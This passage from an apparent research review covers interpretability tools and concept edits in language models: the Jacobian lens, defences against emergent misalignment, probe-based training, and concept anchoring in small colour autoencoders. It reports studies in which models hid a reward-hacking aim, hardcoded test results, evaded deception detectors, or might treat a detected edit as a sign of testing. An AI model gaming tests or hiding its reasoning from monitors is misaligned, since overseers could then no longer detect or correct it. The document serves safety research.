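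The best of the seven fine-tuned models, Qwen 2.5 32B, named the right concept 71.2% of the time. The weakest, Llama 3 8B, detected 43.3% of injections. Before fine-tuning, the seven models detected between 0% and about 8% of them.

Detection probably does not explain many existing steering results. The untrained models noticed few injections even when warned that someone might add a thought. Without this warning, when asked only whether anything seemed unusual, they detected fewer injections and made more false reports. Both studies also added concepts, whereas the blackmail experiment removed them.

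The ability to detect edits could become a problem if later models get better at it. A model that detects an edit could take it as a sign of a test, which would defeat the purpose of removing its suspicion. The usual control, comparing the edit with a random vector of the same length, might not reveal this. Fonseca Rivera and Africa's fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B correctly ignored random vectors 94% of the time, so it could detect the real edit but not the control. It detected 89% of meaningful vectors made with the difference of means, the method used in its training, but only 1% of those made with principal component analysis.

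Training the models to detect edits did not help them resist the edits. Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered five models towards wrong answers to factual questions, and all five gave the intended wrong answer more often after the detection training than before. In Qwen 2.5 32B the rate rose from 21.2% to 34.8%. The training also damaged the models. Gemma's score on a mathematics benchmark fell from 82.8% to 13.0%, so these results are weak evidence of how a capable model would respond if it could detect edits without such losses.

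### Forerunners and outside checks

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the Jacobian lens builds on several earlier methods. The logit lens, from 2020, applies the model's final table of weights directly to earlier states, as if every layer represented words in the same way. The tuned lens fits a correction for each layer to make the result match the model's eventual output. According to *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), the Jacobian lens differs by deriving its correction from the model's own sensitivities instead of fitting it. Hernandez and colleagues had already averaged Jacobians to describe single relations, such as the one from a musician to an instrument. Li and colleagues had used the logit lens to find the intermediate step in two-step questions, then edited that step to change the answer.

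The method is therefore a refinement, and Nanda finds it much less interesting than the evidence that models have a kind of working memory. He points out that, when limited to the next token, the Jacobian lens does only slightly better than the logit lens in Anthropic's quantitative tests. Most of the measured gain comes from including later tokens. The refinement can still matter in practice, as it did when Anthropic trained a model to exploit supposed biases in its reward system and to hide this aim. On ordinary prompts, the Jacobian lens showed the words "reward" and "bias" in this model, while the logit lens showed neither.

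After Anthropic sent them a draft, Nanda and two junior researchers also tried to reproduce the results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. Swapping concepts changed the model's reports in the expected direction, though weakly, and the tests across languages worked. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, which they thought might be due to their own errors or to a weaker model. In two-step questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. One would expect this if the intermediate swap worked by inserting the answer directly, an explanation that Anthropic's timing test had ruled out for Sonnet 4.5. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy, with pairs such as France and Paris, whose directions are closely related. He accepts the paper's main claim about working memory, but its most striking result about reasoning has not yet been cleanly replicated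 in Qwen.

Other groups have extended the method instead of repeating the experiments. In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, Huang and Wang (2026) adapted the lens to models that process images as well as text. Their edits also redirected answers that required several steps of reasoning, and the effects generally grew when they represented a concept by a set of words instead of its name alone. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) found that the lens favours directions along which small disturbances grow in a consistent way across positions. In open models, the lens found such directions more effectively than standard methods. They take no position on whether these directions form a workspace.

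More replications should follow, because the lens takes little compute to make. Nanda's team computed a rough version for a model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour on eight high-end processors. However, outsiders can't check the Claude results directly because they lack access to the weights. Many of the paper's most vivid cases are single transcripts that its researchers chose. They also picked the 28 words for the blackmail experiment from readings on the same six prompts that they then used to test the edit.

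The lens can only identify concepts that have their own token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and a reader has to notice that they belong together. Later layers amplified some sparse autoencoder features more strongly than they amplified the lens vectors, and Gurnee and colleagues take this as a sign that the lens captures only part of the working memory. They also warn that a harmful behaviour could become so practised that it no longer uses these representations. Since the lens looks for concepts wherever ordinary training has left them, its results don't show whether fixing a concept's place beforehand would make an edit more complete.

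## Concept interventions during fine-tuning

Gurnee and colleagues edited finished models, whereas anchoring is meant to start at the beginning of training. A developer can also act on a concept's representation during fine-tuning. This can stop a model from picking up an unwanted trait from its training data, sometimes almost completely, but it may also reduce what else the model learns from that data.

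### What fine-tuning leaves open

Fine-tuning examples specify what a model should write in certain situations, but not what should change inside the model to produce it. Many different changes to the weights would make the example outputs more likely, and they can have very different effects on how the model responds to other inputs.

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security holes. The models then praised dictators and recommended crimes in response to questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The effect largely disappeared when the examples presented the same code as material for a security course, so the code alone can't explain it. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, points out that the rate depended heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues saw misaligned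 answers in 20% of samples on eight questions they had selected, but in only 6% on 48 preregistered questions.

*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) cites one possible explanation for emergent misalignment, which is that a model needs a smaller change to its weights to behave badly in general than to behave badly on only one task. If so, gradient descent would tend to find the general solution first.

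Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in *An Emergent Mirage* but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports significantly lower rates of misalignment after rewriting advice as coding tasks, or the reverse, without changing the content. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tracked eight kinds of misbehaviour in eight open models and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways.

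### Adding the trait so that the weights don't have to

Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025, each of which is a difference of means for a character trait such as evil, sycophancy or a tendency to hallucinate. The vector for evil comes from the model's answers to the same questions under an "evil" system prompt and a "helpful" one.

A developer can subtract the evil vector while the finished model runs, as in ordinary steering. Preventative steering instead adds the vector during fine-tuning and stops adding it afterwards.

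Suppose the model would fit the training data best with 5 units of "evil" in its hidden state, and its weights currently supply none. In ordinary fine-tuning, the weights learn to supply all 5. If the developer supplies s units by steering, the weights only have to learn the rest:

learned amount = 5 − s

With s = 5, the weights learn nothing along this direction, so the evil component returns to zero when the steering stops. If the developer instead steers away from evil during training, with s = −3, the weights learn 8 units to compensate, and all 8 remain after the steering stops.

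This example assumes a single direction and a perfect fit, but the second effect has also occurred in real models. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on bad medical advice while steering them away from a misalignment direction. Broad misalignment rose from about 24% to 50% in the 7-billion-parameter model and from about 19% to 28% in the 32-billion-parameter model. Steering with random vectors did not raise misalignment, and the result held across three training runs at each size.

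Kaczér and colleagues compared preventative steering with other defences, including a penalty for departing from the original model's output probabilities (a KL penalty), a similar penalty on changes to the hidden states, and inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that it is "an evil, malicious assistant". They also mixed 5% ordinary instruction data into the training. This worked best when they selected harmless examples to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the aligned model did.

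The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers from Qwen2.5-7B after fine-tuning on four harmful datasets. "Broad" refers to general questions and "narrow" to new questions from the training domain. Each figure comes from a single run.

| Training data | Broad, no defence | Broad, steering | Broad, selected data | Narrow, no defence | Narrow, steering | Narrow, selected data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
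| Code | 4.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 51.6 | 51.3 | 52.8 |
| Legal | 25.3 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 22.7 | 3.9 | 21.7 |
| Medical | 19.8 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 51.7 | 29.7 | 52.4 |
| Security | 26.3 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 16.8 | 6.2 | 18.2 |

Preventative steering reduced broad misalignment by 96.6% on average, slightly more than the selected data (94.3%) and much more than inoculation prompting. But on three of the four datasets it also prevented much of the narrow learning. Few developers would want a model to learn bad legal advice, but the result suggests that the method interferes with any learning that partly depends on the steered direction.

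Steering mostly preserved the model's ability to learn harmless material. The steered model learned arithmetic with redefined operators about as well as a model without any defence, while training with the KL penalty prevented the model from learning this at all. On questions about texts in Faroese, steering raised the score from 41.6% to 48.8%.

However, steering with an evil vector impaired reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training reinforces the ones that earn a reward. Without steering, a smaller Qwen model improved from 66% to 91% on school mathematics problems. With a weak evil vector it stayed at 66%, and with a strong one it fell to 38%, probably because the vector spoils the answers the model learns from. This can't happen in ordinary fine-tuning, where the examples are fixed texts.

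Researchers have usually checked for a loss of general ability with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested whether that was enough in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They trained three models on data that showed sycophancy or hallucination, using up to 13 strengths of preventative steering. MMLU accuracy varied by at most 2.1 percentage points across the strengths, and the text stayed coherent, but the models' compliance with harmful requests changed substantially.

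In Qwen2.5-7B, steering with the hallucination vector cut the success rate of harmful requests on one benchmark from 72.3% to 4.4%. It reduced hallucination itself much less, to 77.3%. Part of the drop in harmful compliance probably came from undoing an effect of the training data, because training on the hallucination data had made the models far more compliant than training on the sycophancy data had. With the sycophancy vector, the changes were smaller and differed in direction across safety benchmarks. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the success rate on one benchmark rose from 8.2% to 11.9% while compliance on another fell. These were single runs too, but they show that unchanged MMLU scores are poor evidence that a method has no side effects.

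Tang and colleagues measured the trait that the data taught, which is closer to the "narrow" columns in the table, so the smaller reduction in that trait doesn't really contradict the 96.6%.

A low rate of misaligned answers to ordinary questions can also be misleading. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) shows that after common fixes for emergent misalignment, including inoculation prompting, a model can still give misaligned answers when the context contains certain triggers. The paper does not include tests of preventative steering, so its results don't show whether the same happens with that method.

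### Removing the direction during training

Casademunt and colleagues (2025) proposed concept ablation fine-tuning, which removes an unwanted direction from the hidden states throughout training and leaves the finished model unedited. They found the directions with principal component analysis or a sparse autoencoder. The operation is the same as suppression, but its purpose is different. Anything the weights produce along the direction is removed before later layers can use it. Producing it therefore does not help the model fit the data, and gradient descent does not favor it. In the example with 5 units of evil, the learned amount should stay near zero.

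According to Drake and Eberstadt, the method reduced emergent misalignment from fine-tuning on insecure code about tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model and about sixfold in Mistral Small 24B.

Nadaf tested the idea independently on Qwen2.5-14B and found the directions before any harmful training. He had the model write a response, then fed the response back to it twice, first under a system prompt that described the speaker as reckless and then under one that described the speaker as careful. Since the response was identical, the difference in hidden states reflected how the prompt described the speaker. The differences for medicine, finance, sport and code largely shared a small subspace.

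Without a defence, fine-tuning on bad advice produced misaligned answers to 27.7% of general questions. Removing the subspace throughout training reduced this to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Removing the subspace only after fine-tuning, while the model answered, eliminated just 36% of the misalignment. When Nadaf added the subspace to the original model, which had received no harmful training, up to 45.4% of its answers became misaligned. These results strongly suggest that fine-tuning uses the model's existing concept of a reckless speaker.

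With the projection, the model's score for giving bad advice on its own training task fell from 0.902 to 0.000, far more than the 5-point change Nadaf had allowed. This score comes from the same judgements of alignment as the main result, so any defence that improved all answers would lower it. Still, the model clearly did not learn to be reckless in one domain and careful elsewhere. It may have been unable to, if giving reckless medical advice requires the general concept of a reckless speaker.

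The arithmetic above resolves most of the apparent conflict with Drake and Eberstadt's finding that steering away makes things worse. The weights can compensate for subtracting a fixed amount, but a projection erases whatever they add. Nadaf reports that Drake and Eberstadt also tried projection, at two other model sizes, and that it reduced broad misalignment in both.

Developers also need the right direction. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, a model trained on bad medical advice became less misaligned when the researchers removed its own misalignment direction, but more misaligned when they removed a direction taken from a sibling model trained on insecure code. An earlier study found that such directions were very similar across datasets, but its datasets were evidently too alike to show that this holds generally.

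### Holding other concepts still

Nadaf removed the persona subspace from the weight updates to stop the weights from writing along those directions, without touching the activations. Broad misalignment barely changed, at 26.6% with the restriction and 26.7% without it. A plausible reason is that the weights wrote along other directions and later layers turned the result into the same concept.

*Confine to the Task, Anchor the Rest* (Kowsar, Medri and colleagues, 2026) gives a second reason to control both. Concept directions are rarely at right angles, so an update confined to permitted directions can still change the readings of other concepts.

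Their aim is to prevent forgetting, the loss of general knowledge when a developer trains a model for a new task. The method, concept-guided retention, uses a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model to choose two sets of concepts. The task set contains the concepts with the most influence on the new task's training loss. The retention set contains the 128 most active concepts outside the task set. The method then adds two penalties to the training loss:

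loss = task loss + λ₁‖P⊥ΔW‖² + λ₂ × average of ‖f(new state) − f(original state)‖²

ΔW is the change to the weights, and P⊥ keeps only the part whose output lies outside the task concepts' directions. The first penalty therefore confines the update to the task. In the second, f measures the strengths of the retention concepts, so the penalty grows as these strengths move away from the original model's on the same input.

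Kowsar and colleagues tested the method with six kinds of adapter (small trainable additions such as LoRA), and it improved knowledge retention with all of them. Before instruction training, Llama 3.1 8B answered 61.5% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. After training, it answered 27.6% correctly with plain LoRA and 43.5% with LoRA and the two penalties. Its grade for following instructions was also slightly higher with the penalties than with plain LoRA, at 6.2 out of 10 compared with 5.8. With another adapter, AdaptFormer, the penalties raised the TriviaQA score from 38.1% to 59.4%, but the instruction grade fell from 5.0 to 4.4.

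In CLIP, an image model, the penalties improved retention in all 60 combinations of adapter and task. Plain LoRA reduced average accuracy on unrelated images from 82.6% to 74.1%, and the penalties raised it to 80.2%. The main drawback was lower accuracy on tasks that don't involve natural objects, such as reading digits in photographs, where it fell from 89.4% to 85.8%.

Both penalties helped. On one of the image tasks, each alone raised retention from 53% to about 66%, and together they raised it to 72%. Strictly confining the update to the task directions gave 44% retention, which was worse than no restriction.

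The choice of concepts made little difference in the language model. Replacing the retention set with a random selection of concepts lowered the TriviaQA score from 43.5% to 43.4% and the average over three knowledge tests from 22.6% to 22.1%. The chosen set had a clearer advantage in the image model, scoring 72.0% against 69.2% on the same task. These results are good evidence that keeping part of a model's internal state fixed reduces forgetting, but weaker evidence that a developer has to know which concepts to keep fixed.

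Kowsar and colleagues use "anchor" differently from Sparse Concept Anchoring. They find concepts in a trained model with a sparse autoencoder and keep them where they are, whereas Fraser and Wielopolski choose a location first and train the model to put the concept there. Kowsar and colleagues' method depends on what the autoencoder finds, so fine-tuning can still change any second copy of a concept that the autoencoder missed.

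### The danger of hiding a concept from the tool

Many researchers object to any use of a model's internal representations in training. Suppose a probe detects deception, and a developer adds the probe's output to the training loss. Training can then reduce the loss by making the model less deceptive, or by changing how the model represents deception so that the probe misses it. In the second case, the model is as deceptive as before, but the developer can no longer detect this with the probe. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, credit Mowshowitz with the nickname for this practice, "The Most Forbidden Technique".

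The risk seems greatest when gradients pass through the probe, because they then give the exact changes to the hidden states that would lower its reading. Wehner and Fritz penalized probe readings in this way while fine-tuning a small model, Gemma 3 1B, on toxic comments. On the detection scale that AxBench also uses, the probes used in training fell from 0.974 to between 0.942 and 0.958. New probes trained after the fine-tuning scored between 0.957 and 0.973, about the same as without the penalty. The old probes had therefore become somewhat less effective, but the model's toxicity was still easy to detect. However, the test was mild, since the penalty reduced toxic responses only from 38 to 35 in 100. The experiment also used a single random seed.

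They also tried a less direct method, using a probe only to choose which of the original model's responses to prefer. Toxic responses fell from 23 to 14 in 100, and new probes scored 0.926. When a text classifier made the choices in the same training, new probes scored only 0.770. Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference training encourages the model to keep the features the probe uses. I find this doubtful, because in both cases the model learned only from pairs of texts and had no access to the probe or classifier that ranked them. The comparison does show that training on text alone can make a concept harder to detect.

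*The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks where they could cheat by hardcoding the expected test results. Models were penalised when a deception detector responded to their activations. Some became honest. Others evaded the detector through what they wrote, usually by adding a justification for the cheat. In a third group, the internal representations changed so that deceptive text no longer triggered the detector. This change was a side effect of the reinforcement learning and happened with or without the penalty.

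The difference comes from how the penalty affects the weights. In the usual form of reinforcement learning, the reward only determines how strongly to reinforce a text the model has already written, and no gradient passes through the detector. A strong enough penalty, combined with a strong KL penalty, could produce honest models.

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 12B to retract or correct false claims, using probes to supply the reward. The probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the new text, so the trained model could not raise its reward just by changing its own activations. Hallucinations fell by 58% with no loss on standard benchmarks. Only 10 of those 58 points came from the trained model hallucinating less to begin with. The rest depended on running the probes alongside the model and having it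 correct the claims they flagged.

### Does anchoring avoid the problem?

Fraser replies that anchoring gives a model no incentive to hide a concept, because the penalty depends on where the model represents the concept, not on whether it does. This is right about the direct incentive. The loss from a deception penalty falls when the probe's reading falls, whereas the loss from an anchor falls when labelled examples of deception align more closely with the chosen direction. Under anchoring, moving the concept to where the developer would not find it therefore raises the loss.

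A model may keep a second copy of a concept even when training doesn't reward hiding it. For example, a language model could satisfy the penalty with a component that labels text as deceptive, while the layers that produce deception use a different representation. For a developer who wants to remove the concept, the result is the same as if the model had hidden it.

The incentive can also return if a developer uses the anchor in later training. Penalising deception readings at the anchored direction would turn it into an ordinary probe, with all the risks above. Fine-tuning with the direction suppressed is closer to Nadaf's experiment, since the model could fit the data better by rebuilding the concept elsewhere. In that experiment, the model apparently neither found another route nor learned the harmful task. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one model trained briefly through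 a small adapter, and an anchored model might behave differently.

Drift may be the more immediate problem. Taufeeque and colleagues found that representations of deception moved during reinforcement learning even when nothing penalised them. If a developer anchors a concept early in training and then stops applying the penalty, the concept could move before training ends. Fraser's reply does not cover this case because it concerns pressure to hide, and drift can occur without that pressure. One possible remedy is to keep a penalty throughout later training, as Kowsar and colleagues do for the concepts they want to preserve. They did not test it under reinforcement learning or on a concept that a developer had placed in advance.

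## Anchoring a concept in small autoencoders

The only published edits to concepts anchored with Sparse Concept Anchoring (SCA) are in tiny networks that copy colours. Fraser and Wielopolski posted these experiments in December 2025 and published them in April 2026 in the proceedings of a workshop at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Training put red in the chosen place in every run, and suppressing red then worked reliably. Deleting red permanently required an extra penalty to keep other colours out of its dimension, and even then the results varied widely between runs.

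### A network that copies colours

The networks are autoencoders. An encoder turns the input into a short list of numbers, called the latent state, and a decoder has to rebuild the input from that list. In these experiments the input is a colour, written as three numbers between 0 and 1 for its red, green and blue content. Pure red is (1, 0, 0), orange is (1, 0.5, 0) and middle grey is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5).

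The latent state has four or five numbers, compared with three for a colour. The network rescales every state to length one, so only three numbers in a four-number state can vary freely, which is just enough to represent a colour. In the four-dimensional version, the encoder and decoder each have one hidden layer of 16 units, and the whole network has about 260 parameters.

Colours make a convenient test because anyone can calculate how red a colour is and how close it is to orange. With sentences, people may disagree about whether one is deceptive, or whether flattery is closer to deception than sarcasm is. The latent space is also small enough to draw. Red stands in for a concept that a developer might want to remove.

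An autoencoder is an easy case in one important respect, because all the information about the colour passes through a single latent state. No information can bypass an edit to that state, whereas in a transformer, attention might carry information around the edit.

### The training loss

Training minimises a sum of penalties, each multiplied by a weight λ that sets its strength:

loss = copying error + λ₁ × separation + λ₂ × anchor + (other terms, depending on the experiment)

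The copying error is the squared difference between the input colour and the output colour. The other terms act on the latent state after the network has rescaled it:

ẑ = z / |z|

For example, (3, 4, 0, 0) becomes (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0). Only the direction of a state can then carry information, and the cosine between two states measures how similar they are.

| Term | Formula | Applies to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
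| Separation | Average of (ẑᵢ · ẑⱼ)¹⁰⁰ over all pairs in a batch | All samples | Pushes nearly identical states apart |
| Anchor | 1 − ẑ · v | Labelled samples | Pulls states towards the direction v |
| Subspace | Sum of squares of the numbers outside the chosen dimensions | Labelled samples | Pulls states into the chosen dimensions |
| Anti-anchor | max(0, ẑ · v) | All samples | Pushes states at least 90 degrees away from v |
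| Anti-subspace | Sum of squares of the numbers in the chosen dimensions | All samples | Pushes states out of the chosen dimensions |

The exponent of 100 makes the separation term act mainly on states that are very close together. Two states 8 degrees apart have a cosine of 0.99, so the penalty is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. At 18 degrees the cosine is 0.95 and the penalty drops to 0.006. The term therefore breaks up clumps without forcing unrelated colours to be at right angles.

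For red, the anchor direction v is the first dimension, (1, 0, 0, 0). A labelled state of (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) has a penalty of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, which falls to zero if the state reaches v. In some experiments, Fraser and Wielopolski also used the subspace term to pull vivid colours of every hue into the first two dimensions. The state above lies in those dimensions, so its subspace penalty is zero, but the penalty for (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0) would be 0.64. The subspace term arranges the hues as a colour wheel and makes the plots easier to read, but suppressing red does not depend on this arrangement.

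The two repulsive terms are for permanent deletion. The anti-subspace term pushes every colour out of the first dimension, and the anti-anchor term pushes every colour away from (−1, 0, 0, 0, 0), the point opposite red. Neither term requires labels. The anti-subspace term works directly against the anchor because it pushes red out of the first dimension too.

A schedule resolves this conflict. The anti-subspace term is strong at first and clears the dimension. The anchor term dominates from around step 200 of 1,500, and by step 750 the anti-subspace term has almost disappeared. Red then moves into a dimension that the autoencoder has already learned not to use for the other colours.

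Fraser and Wielopolski needed schedules like this in every experiment because they found no constant weights that worked well. They tuned the schedules by hand while watching plots of the latent space change during training. This is practical with four dimensions but would be much harder with 4,096.

The schedules also give a little evidence about whether a concept drifts once the penalty stops. In both main experiments, the extra penalties fade to zero by step 1,425, so the last 75 steps train the network only to copy its input, and red was still in place at the end. A language model would be a much harder test, because its later training is long and changes the task.

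### Forerunners and the argument for acting early

Earlier methods also gave classes or concepts a place in a network's latent space. In 2016 Wen and colleagues studied centre loss for face recognition. It gives each person a centre in that space and penalises the distance between the centre and that person's photographs. The network learns the centres during training, so their positions aren't known beforehand. Concept whitening, which Chen, Bei and Rudin introduced for image recognition in 2020, is closer to anchoring. It replaces a standard rescaling step with a transformation that aligns the network's axes with chosen concepts, using example images of each. Some autoencoders with labelled classes even fix each class at preset coordinates.

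SCA differs from these methods mainly in fixing only one or a few concepts, using few labels, and leaving the rest of the space to form during training. It also differs in purpose, because it fixes a concept in place so that it can be edited later. Gradient routing shares that purpose but controls which weights an example can change instead of adding a penalty.

The case for doing this during training rests partly on a 2019 paper by Achille, Rovere and Soatto on critical periods. They found that a network's pattern of connections becomes hard to reshape after the early part of training. If so, a developer who waits until the model is finished has to work with whatever structure it has.

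The colour experiments do not test this argument, because Fraser and Wielopolski did not compare early anchors with late ones. In the model that used only attraction, the anchor was strongest around the middle of training, when it rotated the colour wheel until red pointed in the right direction. This is mild evidence against the argument, since the network was evidently still flexible enough to make that change. But rotating a whole wheel is presumably easier than separating two entangled concepts, and removal depends on separation.

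### How few labels the method needs

Each model saw 96,064 samples, of which about 83 had the label "red", or 0.09%. Fraser and Wielopolski made the labels unreliable on purpose, to imitate the automatic labelling of web text. Each time a colour came up, chance decided whether it got the label:

probability of "red" = 0.08 × [r(1 − g/2 − b/2)]⁸

Here r, g and b are the colour's red, green and blue content. Pure red gets the label 8% of the time and orange 0.8% of the time. In experiments that also organised the vivid colours, about 108 samples had a second label for this purpose.

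The supervision was less sparse than the figure of 0.09% suggests, because the samples are repeated draws from only 512 distinct colours. Each colour came up about 188 times. By the formula above, pure red would have received about 15 of the 83 labels, and roughly 30 of the 512 colours, or 6%, would have received the label at least once. A language model sees most of its training text only once or a few times, so its developer could not rely on such repetition.

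The label noise was also mild. The labels missed most reds but were never applied to blue or green, because a colour with no red in it had zero probability of being labelled. Someone labelling text for deception would also mark some honest sentences as deceptive. The experiments show that the method tolerates missing labels and near misses, but not how well it works with labels that are plainly wrong.

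### Suppressing red

For each experiment, Fraser and Wielopolski trained 60 networks that differed only in their random starting points, and reported detailed results for one of them. They measured damage by the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences in red, green and blue. It is 0 for a perfect copy and 1 if white comes out as black.

The table shows how much the error rose for each colour. The first two columns are for the model trained with attraction only, from the notebook *Experiment 2.4.1*. The last two are for the model in which repulsion had reserved a dimension for red, from *Experiment 2.9.1*.

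| Colour | Attraction only, suppression | Attraction only, weight ablation | Reserved dimension, suppression | Reserved dimension, weight ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.284 | 0.333 | 0.213 | 0.343 |
| Orange | 0.154 | 0.137 | 0.128 | 0.143 |
| Pink | 0.158 | 0.148 | 0.103 | 0.124 |
| Yellow | 0.046 | 0.031 | 0.036 | 0.024 |
| Magenta | 0.048 | 0.034 | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Lime and purple | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
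| Teal | 0.000 | 0.140 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Azure | 0.000 | 0.153 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Cyan | 0.000 | 0.341 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

In the attraction-only model, suppression turned red into a dark grey but left lime and purple, which are each a quarter of the way round the colour wheel from red, intact. It also left black, white and the greys intact.

Suppressing red also distorted nearby colours. The measured error for orange was 0.154, close to the 0.167 that would result from turning it into middle grey. Pink also came out almost as wrong as if the decoder had replaced it with grey. A reader could easily miss this because the table in the published paper covers only red and colours that suppression should leave alone.

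The purpose of the intervention determines whether the damage to orange counts as a side effect. The projection is meant to affect colours in proportion to how much red they contain, and *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* presents this as the right behaviour. But a developer who wanted to remove deception and keep fiction, bluffing and tact might count damage to those related concepts as a side effect.

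Cyan, the color opposite red on the wheel, escaped suppression because the code in *Experiment 2.4.1* uses the one-sided version. This version protects cyan by construction, so training had little to do with the result.

To measure selectivity, Fraser and Wielopolski calculated how closely the error followed the square of each colour's similarity to red. The R² was 0.99, where 1 would mean that the errors lie exactly on a straight line. This supports the rule that suppression removes a share c² of a state, but only indirectly, because the similarity comes from a hand-made formula based on hue, saturation and brightness, not from the measured angle between the latent states.

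R² also doesn't measure the size of the effect. An edit that barely changed red could still score 0.99 if it changed other colours even less, and in the right proportions. Readers therefore need to consider the score together with the error for red itself.

### Deleting red permanently

Weight ablation here zeroes the weights into and out of the first latent number. Nobody can switch the ablation off at run time, which would matter for a model with public weights.

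Unlike suppression, it takes effect before the network rescales the state. Suppose the encoder's output for red is (5, 0.06, −0.08, 0). If the first number becomes zero, the remaining vector is (0, 0.06, −0.08, 0), which has length 0.1. Rescaling stretches it to length 1, giving (0, 0.6, −0.8, 0). The decoder then produces the colour for that position, which is determined by two small numbers that hardly affected the result before.

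In the attraction-only model, weight ablation damaged cyan as badly as red. Both colours used the first dimension, red at its positive end and cyan at its negative end, and zeroing the weights removes both ends. The ablation also damaged cyan's neighbours, teal and azure. Training with an anchor alone had put red in the right place but had not stopped other colours from using the same dimension.

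Fraser first tried to fix this in the experiment before *Experiment 2.9* by adding only the anti-anchor term, to keep colours away from the point opposite red. It did, but the ablation then removed far more than red. He suspected that the network was too small to satisfy all the penalties at once, so he added a fifth latent dimension, and a second hidden layer in both the encoder and the decoder. The larger network worked much better, although in that run a reddish orange ended up with a higher error than pure red.

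The final version used both repulsive terms (last column of the table). Red's error rose to 0.343 and cyan was unharmed. Orange and pink were still harmed, so the effect was confined to red and its close relatives rather than to red alone.

A run-time alternative could also spare cyan without a reserved dimension. Fraser and Wielopolski call it repulsion, but it is unrelated to the repulsive training terms. It rotates a state away from red until the two are nearly at right angles, keeping the state's length at one, and does not change states on the far side of the wheel. In the attraction-only model, it gave red the same error as weight ablation, 0.333, because both edits send pure red to nearly the same point.

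They also tried removing a concept that needs two dimensions. They trained a model with only the subspace term for vivid colours and no anchor for red, then deleted both dimensions. The errors rose to 0.33 for red, 0.31 for cyan, 0.19 for purple and 0.16 for lime, while black, grey and white stayed at zero. This is the best evidence so far that anchoring can work for circular concepts such as the days of the week, at least when a developer wants to remove the whole circle.

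### Are 1/4 and 1/3 bounds?

Fraser and Wielopolski predicted how large red's error should be after each edit. Suppression reduces the state for pure red to a row of zeros, which the decoder never met in training. Its output then depends only on its biases, the constants it adds whatever the input. If these produce middle grey, the error is

[(1 − 0.5)² + (0 − 0.5)² + (0 − 0.5)²] / 3 = 1/4

Weight ablation leaves a state of full length that points in an arbitrary direction. If the resulting colour is equally likely to be any colour at all, then each of its three numbers is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The average of u² for such a number u is 1/3, and so is the average of (1 − u)². The expected error is therefore

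[1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3] / 3 = 1/3

The paper calls these values "theoretical bounds" and describes the measured errors as approaching them. The values are predictions, and each depends on a guess about what the decoder does without its usual input. They are not upper bounds, because both headline errors, 0.284 and 0.343, exceed them. The maximum possible error is 1, which would result if red came out as cyan.

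The guess of middle grey is only roughly right. Suppression raised red's error to 0.284 in the attraction-only model and 0.23 in a similar model without the penalty on vivid colours, but only to 0.213 in the model with a reserved dimension. When the right answer is pure red, any shade of grey gives an error of at least 2/9 (about 0.222), so the last model's output must still have had more red than the average of its green and blue. *Experiment 2.9.1* includes suppression only for comparison, and according to its notes, this model "was not really designed for it".

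The errors after weight ablation are closer to the predicted value than they should be. If red turned into a random colour, the error would average 1/3, with a standard deviation of about 0.17. Yet it was between 0.33 and 0.343 in all four of the models that the paper describes in detail, which would be unlikely if the direction really were random.

Perhaps red usually ends up near the same colour. Black is a good candidate, since replacing pure red with black gives an error of exactly 1/3. When Fraser and Wielopolski deleted the two hue dimensions, red, green and blue did come out darker, while yellow, cyan and magenta came out brighter. They attribute this to the shape of the colour cube, where red, green and blue lie closer to black and the other three lie closer to white.

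An error of about 1/3 doesn't prove that nothing red remains, either. Replacing red with yellow or magenta also gives an error of exactly 1/3, although both contain as much red as red itself. Judging whether an ablation has eliminated the concept requires looking at the output colours, which the paper's plots show, as well as the error.

For a developer, a limit on the damage to other concepts would be more useful than a prediction of the effect on the target. The geometry was a better guide to this damage than to the effect on the target. As it predicts, both edits left colours at right angles to red almost unchanged, provided that no colour lay at the opposite end of red's dimension when the weights were zeroed.

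### Sixty runs and one headline model

The errors in the table come from two networks that did unusually well. For each experiment, Fraser and Wielopolski compared the 60 networks on selectivity, copying error and how well training had organised the latent space. They shortlisted those that no other network beat on every measure, which left 4 for suppression and 22 for weight ablation. They then chose the network with the highest selectivity from each shortlist.

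| | Chosen model | Average of 60 runs | Worst run | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression, attraction only (R²) | 0.99 | 0.95 ± 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Weight ablation, reserved dimension (R²) | 0.98 | 0.86 ± 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.98 |

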